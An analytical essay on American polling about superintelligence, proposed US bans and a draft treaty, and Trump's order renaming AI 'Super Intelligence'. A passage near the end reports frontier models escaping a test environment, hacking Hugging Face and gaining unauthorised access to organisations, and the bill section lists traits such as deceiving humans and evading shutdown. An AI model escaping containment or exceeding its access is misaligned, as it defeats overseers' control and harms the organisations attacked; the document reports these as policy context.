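Most Americans do not want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions. Pollsters have found a majority of roughly the same size since 2023, though the exact figure depends on how the question is worded. Tegmark reached 95% only by counting everyone who had not picked the most enthusiastic answer.

### The poll FLI released with the Statement

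Three days before it published the Statement, FLI released a poll of 2,000 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, interviewed the respondents online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Before asking respondents about "superhuman AI", the firm told them that such systems "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). This definition is about as strict as the one in the Statement's context paragraph, so the poll concerns the technology that FLI wants to prohibit.

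Respondents also read six examples, including inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war. The description named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intended to build superhuman AI. It said many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", a claim that convinced few respondents. It ended with the "enormous benefits" that supporters expect and the "extreme risks" that critics fear.

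People took both sides of that argument seriously. Solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI for 67% of them, and possible human extinction was a good reason not to for 66%. When the firm asked how superhuman AI should be developed, they answered as follows (the options are in the firm's paraphrase, and the figures marked "about" come from subtracting one published figure from another):

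| Answer | Share of adults | Bryson Gillette's label |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | Not bought in |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | About 34% | Not bought in |
| A middle answer | 16% | Ambiguous |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% | Bought in |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | Bought in |
| Everyone else | About 4% | None |

The first two rows add up to FLI's headline figure of 64%. In the press release, Hardin presented all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe. That understates the opposition, since nearly half of them answered "never".

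FLI's headline figure of 73% for robust regulation comes from a different question, in which people rated several approaches one by one. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 12% opposed it. An immediate pause until developers prove safety had 64% support, which happens to match FLI's other headline figure.

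People who rate policies one at a time can support several that conflict. Regulating AI "like software" was among the three most popular approaches, although governments regulate most software very lightly. Among the people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group too. The group is 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone make up almost 6% of all adults, more than the 5% who, according to FLI, support the "status quo of unregulated development".

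Bryson Gillette also found more opposition among people who knew more about AI. Of those with high knowledge scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the firm's quiz covered whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had followed alarming news about AI would have scored better, so the quiz partly measured exposure to reasons for worry.

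### Where the 95% comes from

Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

The remaining 95% includes the 64% who were against developing superhuman AI now or ever, and the roughly 4% who fit none of the groups. It also includes the 16% with ambiguous views, who tended to want national regulators to decide how to develop advanced AI. The other 11% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and FLI's pollster had classed them as supporters. About a third of Tegmark's 95% had therefore not opposed building superhuman AI.

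He can partly defend the sentence by pointing to the word "race", because someone content with normal business processes has not asked for one. But most readers would take the sentence to mean that 95% oppose what the companies are doing, which the poll doesn't show. By the same method, Meta could announce that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban, since only 30% chose "never". The fair figure for opposition is 64%, which is still a clear majority.

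A 2025 Gallup survey broadly supports the 5% figure, since it also found that few Americans want AI developed as quickly as possible. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In response, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

### Polls that named superintelligence

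In February 2026 pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters about the Statement's demand, using almost the same wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 69% agreed that development should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure. The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

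This question is the closest match to the Statement's text, but its placement in the survey encouraged agreement. It came under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", just after two principles about human control that more than 80% had endorsed, and people who have agreed twice are more likely to agree a third time. None of the earlier questions had explained what superintelligence was, which may be why almost twice as many people were unsure about prohibiting it as about the two principles.

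Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked likely voters in September 2026 about the bill from Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68% in favour and 25% against, with 63% support among Republicans. The bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who liked only the pause had to accept or reject both. The ban is also stricter than FLI's, which governments could lift.

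Support in the Data for Progress poll was almost the same as in February, but opposition was nearly three times as high. The answer options probably explain much of the difference in opposition. The February pollsters put "not sure" in the middle of the scale, where it attracts people with mild doubts, while only 7% of respondents in the Data for Progress poll were undecided.

Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again at the end of September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The firm defined this for them as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. In the same poll, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

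### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Several other polls came out around the end of September 2026, when technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves. Most of these pollsters asked about AI in general. They also interviewed people during a burst of frightening news, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

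Support fell when pollsters proposed a pause. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's finding that 48% favoured pausing development of "more advanced AI models" and 31% favoured continuing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes the same result as support for pausing "AI development", which sounds like a much wider policy. It also reports that 22% didn't know.

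Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Similarly, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow" in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

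The CBS finding is compatible with the Statement, although Sacks or Krishnan could quote it against the Statement. FLI wants to keep AI tools and prohibit one kind of system, and someone who wants slower AI and no superintelligence would give the answers that CBS and Bryson Gillette recorded.

Competition with China is a harder issue for FLI, because most people in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is difficult to combine with slowing down. When Reuters/Ipsos pollsters asked people to choose, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the world. That result is encouraging for FLI, but "safely and responsibly" is an easy phrase to support, and the pollsters didn't tell respondents how far the United States might fall behind.

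| Pollster | When | Sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe | Bryson Gillette |
| FLI poll | 19–20 February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 69% agree, 9% disagree | Future of Life Institute |
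| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Blaze |
| YouGov, for CBS | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it; very few would stop it | CBS News |
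| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI is good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right | Los Angeles Times |

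### How much the wording matters

Headline figures on extinction risk can depend heavily on which answers are counted. The 63% in Politico's poll includes 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. Without them, the figure drops to 37%. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a similar result from an October poll for ABC and the *Washington Post*, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction.

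The word "superintelligence" might itself alarm people. A 2018 survey, summarised by AI Impacts, used the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead and found 31% in favour of developing it and 27% against. But its definition was machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, a much lower standard than superintelligence, and the interviews took place four years before ChatGPT's release. Because the definition and date also differ from those in the recent polls, the gap in support can't be attributed to the term.

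Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll offers a better comparison, because the same people answered about two kinds of AI. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals, 57% were opposed and 17% said "never". For superhuman AI, 64% were opposed and 30% said "never". The share saying "never" nearly doubled, but overall opposition rose only seven points. Most people who object to superintelligence also object to weaker AI that the Statement would allow.

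Even this comparison changes the whole description, not just the label. None of the results above isolates the effect of the word "superintelligence." To do that, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give both halves the same definition, labeled "superintelligence" for one half and "highly capable AI" for the other.

In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, used a short and a more detailed question to ask Americans whether they preferred to slow AI down or speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that 72% chose slowing down in both versions, while support for speeding up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the detailed one. The extra detail seems to have helped undecided people choose a side without changing the minds of those who wanted to slow down.

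### Whether opinion moved

None of the pollsters above has published results for the same question about superintelligence from both October 2025 and late 2026. Bryson Gillette's figure went from 64% to 58% in a year, but opposition may not have fallen. The first poll covered all adults and let them choose "only once safe", while the second covered registered voters and asked about companies building superintelligence. These differences in design could explain the entire six-point drop.

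An older poll suggests that opinion has changed little. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported in September 2023 that 63% of 1,118 Americans thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* adds that 16% disagreed and 21% were unsure. Majorities against superintelligence have stayed between 58% and 69% since then, through the Statement and two FLI polls.

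Attitudes to AI in general may have soured slightly. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. A three-point change between two samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

The longer-term increase is also smaller than it looks. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, and 64% said so in AP-NORC's survey three years later. But 19% of AIMS respondents were uncertain, while AP-NORC recorded almost no one as uncertain. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose only from about 60% to 65%.

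### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Statement's second condition for lifting a prohibition, public buy-in, was not met in the United States when FLI wrote it and has not been met since. Only 16% of American adults supported superhuman AI in October 2025, and no later poll suggests anything close to a majority. These polls did not measure opinion in China, India or Europe, whose people would have to live with the same superintelligence.

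Low public support for superintelligence is not the same as support for a ban, however. Roughly two-thirds of people favour a ban when a pollster describes one, but many of them have probably never thought about how it would work. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept government monitoring of data centres or slower progress in medicine as consequences of a ban.

The 2025 poll also gives a rough idea of how much buy-in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could ever expect. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, acceptance would reach about 66% (34 + 16 + 16), assuming that this satisfied everyone who had asked for safety first and that everyone with an ambiguous view went along. The 30% who said "never" would still object. FLI called the 64% on its own side "a strong consensus", so by that standard 66% in favour should count as strong buy-in.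 Bannon would probably disagree, because his objection is about workers.

A better survey would inform respondents first, as the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does. It gives people a briefing and the main arguments on each side before asking what the government should do. It surveyed 1,202 adults this way about AI regulation in July and August 2025, after an earlier survey in March 2024. For superintelligence, FLI and the companies could agree on the briefing, which would remove the suspicion that either had slanted the question.

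The question should also be about a real decision. A government would learn much more from asking "Should OpenAI be allowed to train GPT-7, given this safety evidence and these expected job losses?" than from asking about superintelligence in the abstract. Pollsters would need to repeat the question over months, since a single poll after a frightening or exciting week could mislead, and they would have to count undecided people as undecided. The government would also have to set the required level of support before seeing the results. Otherwise each side could choose the calculation that suits it, as Tegmark did with the 5%.

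## Whether a prohibition can be written into law

Legislators can write a prohibition on superintelligence into a bill, but no legislature had passed one by late November 2026. The most developed attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. It includes a threshold, a regulator and penalties, all of which FLI left out of the Statement. But because it is designed to catch superintelligence early, it would probably also outlaw AI that companies already sell.

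### Two earlier bills in the Senate

The idea of preventing superintelligence reached Congress three weeks before FLI published the Statement. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Department staff would propose options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalisation. A developer who deployed a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

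According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, Hawley's testing rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. His definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, which neither of FLI's definitions requires. Hawley wanted the government to gather evidence before Congress decided what to forbid.

On 25 March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the whole demand of FLI's Statement, including both conditions. The quotation is in the bill's findings, which explain why Congress is acting but have no legal force of their own. The findings also quote FLI's 2023 pause letter and Altman's 2023 post on governing superintelligence.

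The binding part would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. None of those laws would have to prohibit superintelligence. A site can qualify as an AI data centre by having a capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of computers. An inspector could check these features in an afternoon. But the moratorium would block a new data centre that only ran office chatbots, while still letting a company train its next model in a data centre it already had.

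### What the Sanders–Casar bill forbids

Sanders and Casar announced their second, broader bill on 3 September, before releasing its full text, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

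Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition in those three weeks. Their first summary covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

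This definition is close to the one in FLI's press release and has the same weaknesses, because whether an AI qualifies as superintelligent depends on which domains a regulator counts and which humans she compares it with.

Under a second test in the bill, which FLI's definitions lack, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, however poor it is at everything else. A program that could plan and carry out a devastating pandemic might therefore qualify. The first summary had extended this test to "undermining" the US government, which a hostile prosecutor might have applied to an effective propaganda tool. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

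### The ban on precursors

Both tests, like the Statement's definition, describe only a finished system. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them would make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

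The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyber-attacks.

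Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors have already said today's models do some of this. In their September press release, the sponsors claim that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill would outlaw leading models as soon as it took effect.

Reason is hostile to most regulation, but this objection is hard to answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. His assurance holds for the pause, which applies only to large models. But the ban on precursors, as Reason describes it, has no minimum size, and Roll Call's brief description of the deception trait would cover even a poker program that bluffs.

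Sanders and Casar could fix much of this by tying each trait to a test and a score, similar to what Amodei proposed in June. A developer could then find out whether a model was legal before breaking the law. Under the wording "could lead to", the developer would have to guess how a court would judge a chain of events that hasn't happened.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the House version generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A 20-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, could do that much computing in about three weeks. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold, so the pause would cover models of a size that companies were already training in 2022.

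During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Read literally, that would stop a company from fine-tuning a released model to fix a security flaw, which can't be what the sponsors want.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide), the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

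Under the computing threshold, the department would not have to predict whether Ball's GPT-7 would be a superintelligence. Officials could demand a plan for any large model and then examine the risks.

The law's effect would depend heavily on who is president. HK01 reports that the president would appoint the head of the department, who could change the computing threshold every year. A president who disliked the law could appoint someone who would raise the threshold and write lenient rules. One who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, since the department has to be fully staffed before the pause can end. A board of scientists would advise the department, which could easily ignore the advice.

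The permanent ban also lacks the Statement's two conditions. Superintelligence would stay illegal until Congress changed the law, even if the public were enthusiastic and every scientist agreed it was safe. Sanders and Casar therefore don't have to measure consensus or buy-in, and they avoid Ball's objection that a temporary ban needs an official builder. But signatories who hope for a safe superintelligence, as Bengio does, would be backing something stricter than the Statement they signed.

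### Prison terms and the nuclear comparison

The maximum sentence would be 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that it would apply to certain company decision-makers and people outside companies who recklessly broke the law. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their assets and be forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty".

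The comparison with nuclear weapons law is loose. The Atomic Energy Act is harsher, with a minimum sentence of 25 years for developing an atomic weapon, but it applies to people who knowingly take part. The Sanders–Casar bill would also punish recklessness, which usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk.

That difference matters more for AI than for bombs. People who build an atomic weapon know they are building one, but a developer often can't tell what a model will be able to do until after training it. An executive who approved a large training run, suspecting that the result might speed up AI research, could therefore be risking prison. The sponsors might reply that they want to deter exactly that decision, but the threat would be fairer if the list of banned traits were clearer.

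### The bill's prospects

Some people at AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and did not want to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

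Some people who worry about superintelligence did not endorse the statement. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable AI deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in a Republican Congress, where it had little chance of passing, and it was still in committee in November. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. But HK01 reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original House sponsors, said a pause and a ban should be at the top of the party's agenda on day one. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according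 to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Even if every Democrat voted for the Sanders-Casar bill, its supporters would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence".

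Casar has since suggested a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November he wrote "Ban RSI" on X, and then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on that subject might attract some Republicans. According to Reason, his post came a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

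A skinny bill would avoid the argument about what superintelligence is, but Casar would need to define recursive self-improvement. His existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. One engineer might ask a model to write part of a training program and check every line. A second might approve the model's work without reading it closely, and a third might let the model choose, run and interpret experiments overnight. Most people would call only the last case anything like self-improvement, but there are many small steps between the first and the last. An inspector couldn't tell from the finished model who did the work, and would also need access to the company's internal records.

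### The draft treaty

American law alone could not stop a laboratory in China. Sanders and Casar want their new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, and would also use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

A draft international agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, from November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House bill, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could check. A technical body set up by the member states would verify compliance and could revise the limits.

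Sixteen chips is about two ordinary AI servers, so a limit that low would bring many universities and small companies under international inspection. The limit is low because a government could otherwise hide a large training run by dividing it among many small sites.

The draft treaty handles existing AI better than the Sanders–Casar bill does. It would freeze progress but let people keep using current models, whereas the bill's ban on precursors could make it illegal even to possess some of them. The treaty also restricts research, because its computing limit would weaken as methods improved. If developers made their methods three times as efficient every year, then after two years a training run just below the limit could achieve what had previously taken about nine times as much computing.

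A government cannot be imprisoned, so the treaty relies on other penalties. Members could respond to a dangerous project with escalating measures, including sabotage and, in the extreme, military force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to do this even without a treaty. A treaty would at least require them to agree in advance on what counted as a violation. No government has adopted the draft. The United States and China would have to lead the effort, but neither has shown any sign of doing so.

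### The British campaign

In Britain, ControlAI has taken the slower approach of persuading politicians one at a time. It began collecting their signatures before FLI published the Statement, and by December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They agreed that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, but supporting binding rules commits them to less than voting for a ban would.

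Alex Sobel went further with his bill of 8 September 2026. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, called it the world's first. That is correct by date of introduction, since Sobel introduced his bill two weeks before Sanders introduced his, but Sanders had announced his plan five days before Sobel's bill. MPs can introduce a bill without the government's support, but such bills rarely become law without it.

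### Repeating the two conditions

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is the closest thing to a successor to the Statement and repeats the two conditions among its 34 principles. It does not name a body to judge whether they have been met. It proposes criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, but this would not by itself stop a company from developing a superintelligence that had not yet hurt anyone.

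| Text | What it would forbid | Who would decide | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill, September 2025 | Deploying a model above 10²⁶ operations without joining the testing programme | Energy Department tests; Congress decides on further rules | At least $1 million a day |
| Sanders's data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress, by passing further laws | Possible loss of future permits |
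| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, systems with precursor traits and, temporarily, work on models of at least 10²⁵ operations | New federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations and dangerous research | Technical body of member states | Escalating action against the project |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Superintelligence until both conditions hold | Not specified | Criminal liability for executives after serious harm |

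The declaration's supporters have moved towards legislation since then. Roll Call published a photograph of Sanders speaking at a "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI legislation in Washington on 15 September, eight days before he introduced his bill. The assembly's name suggests a link with the declaration, but the bill's sponsors left out the declaration's two conditions.

### The industry's calls for pacing

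By then, company leaders and researchers were asking for a different kind of restraint. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had asked in July only for the means to slow AI down. In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation.

Both titles use the official word, "frontier", which suits what the signatories and Amodei ask for. Pacing restricts how quickly the best models improve. If companies agreed to halve that speed, they would still build superintelligence eventually. TechRadar makes a similar contrast between Sanders and OpenAI, which has described raising the limits on AI's intelligence gradually as safety methods improve.

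Sanders has used the executives' words to argue for going further. His data-centre bill cites Hassabis saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei saying he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. These are real concessions, but both men attached a condition that only governments can meet, so an executive can support a worldwide pause and keep building until one exists.

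### At the United Nations

Governments showed no sign of meeting that condition in September 2026. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the day after Trump promised the General Assembly he would encourage superintelligence, the heads of AI companies urged the UN to act. Sanders introduced his bill the same day and urged Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi, who was on a state visit to Washington. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

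Judging by its title, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models," which heads of state published that month, was also closer to Amodei's position than to FLI's.

### What can be traced to the Statement

Sanders's data-centre bill quotes the Statement, which is the clearest trace of it in any bill. Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, months before the summer's security incidents, so they can't explain the quotation. The declaration repeats the Statement's two conditions just as directly, but FLI endorsed both documents, so the repetition shows persistence more than influence on anyone new.

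The September bill is harder to attribute to the Statement. Sanders had quoted the Statement six months earlier, and his new bill would prohibit the same thing under the same name. But according to MeriTalk, his office cited recent events as its reasons: OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company.

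Those models were frontier models that escaped their developers' control, not superintelligences, and a rule about containment and testing would address that more directly than a ban on superintelligence. The incidents probably explain why Sanders acted in September, and the Statement may help explain why he chose a prohibition. He might have chosen one anyway, since Hawley's bill shows that a senator could consider preventing superintelligence before FLI had asked anyone to.

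## Who decides what the word means

Sanders and Casar can define superintelligence in their bill, but they can't decide what anyone else means by it. There are four separate ways to control a word: introducing it, making it official, defining it, and getting other people to repeat it. In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for all AI in official documents. He has had less influence over what companies, journalists and other governments call it, and his administration has not published its own definition.

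### Introducing the word

The companies made "superintelligence" widely known in 2025, but neither they nor the campaigners invented the word. Trump was the last to adopt it, after considering several other names.

On 19 September 2026 Donald Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to vote on a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The choices were Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the new name would be "super intelligence", which had not been one of the choices. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes him crediting the change to the "biggest, smartest and greatest people anywhere in the world". He may have meant technology executives, some of whom had been using the word for more than a year.

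Trump's main complaint was about the word "artificial". He told the UN that it makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake" (Boston 25 News, *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'*). Altman had made almost the same complaint in 2015. The Amazon founder Jeff Bezos agreed with Trump in a Fox News interview, comparing the term to artificial sweeteners and fragrances (InfoCom, *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, 2026). They have a point, since people often use "artificial" for an inferior copy, but the word can also just mean made by people, as every AI system is.

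Trump's claim that the new name is more accurate is much weaker. The old name was unflattering, but the new one, in its usual sense, describes no existing system. Merriam-Webster defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human intelligence, as Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?* pointed out. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the same objection the day after the speech.

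The history of the old name, "artificial intelligence", suggests that a word can spread without official support. John McCarthy and three other researchers used it in a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a summer project at Dartmouth College. No president ordered people to use it, but it was still in use all over the world seventy-one years later.

### Fixing it in official use

Trump signed the executive order on 29 September, hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch. The White House published the official version as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times reprinted the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump credits American scientists with naming the field of artificial intelligence. He argues that today's "frontier systems" far exceed what anyone imagined when the name was new, because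 they "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans do what used to be impossible. He concludes that as these systems improve, they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Officials may find this rule hard to follow when they answer letters about artificial intelligence.

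The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, because only Congress can do that. A civil servant announcing a research grant would write that it supports Super Intelligence, but would still have to cite the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act by its proper name. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalties.

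Even so, the change could be a nuisance for companies. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal language may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. A firm might have to describe the same diagnostic software as SI in a federal tender and as AI to a state regulator.

Some officials changed their language before the order existed. Soon after Trump's UN speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told staff in the bureau that deals with the UN to replace the old term in all their documents. American representatives said "SI" at the Security Council the next day. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

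Other agencies took longer. InfoCom reported that the government's websites had not fully changed by 8 October. The Food and Drug Administration began using the new terms on 16 November and told companies that they had no new obligations when submitting information to it. The Commerce Department used them in a notice about an export programme on 27 November.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, held a roundtable under the new terminology on 9 November. On 3 December it published its chief accountant's statement "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", which Newsroom America reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A reader who knew only Bostrom's definition might take the title to mean that companies already use machines far more intelligent than any human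 to prepare their accounts.

The word "frontier" is still used for the most capable models, since "Super Intelligence" now means every kind of AI. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about controls and audits. NDTV Profit, an Indian business outlet, names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its promises concern frontier models.

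Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Arnold & Porter thinks the accord could still have some legal effect, because voluntary promises can shape what people later regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

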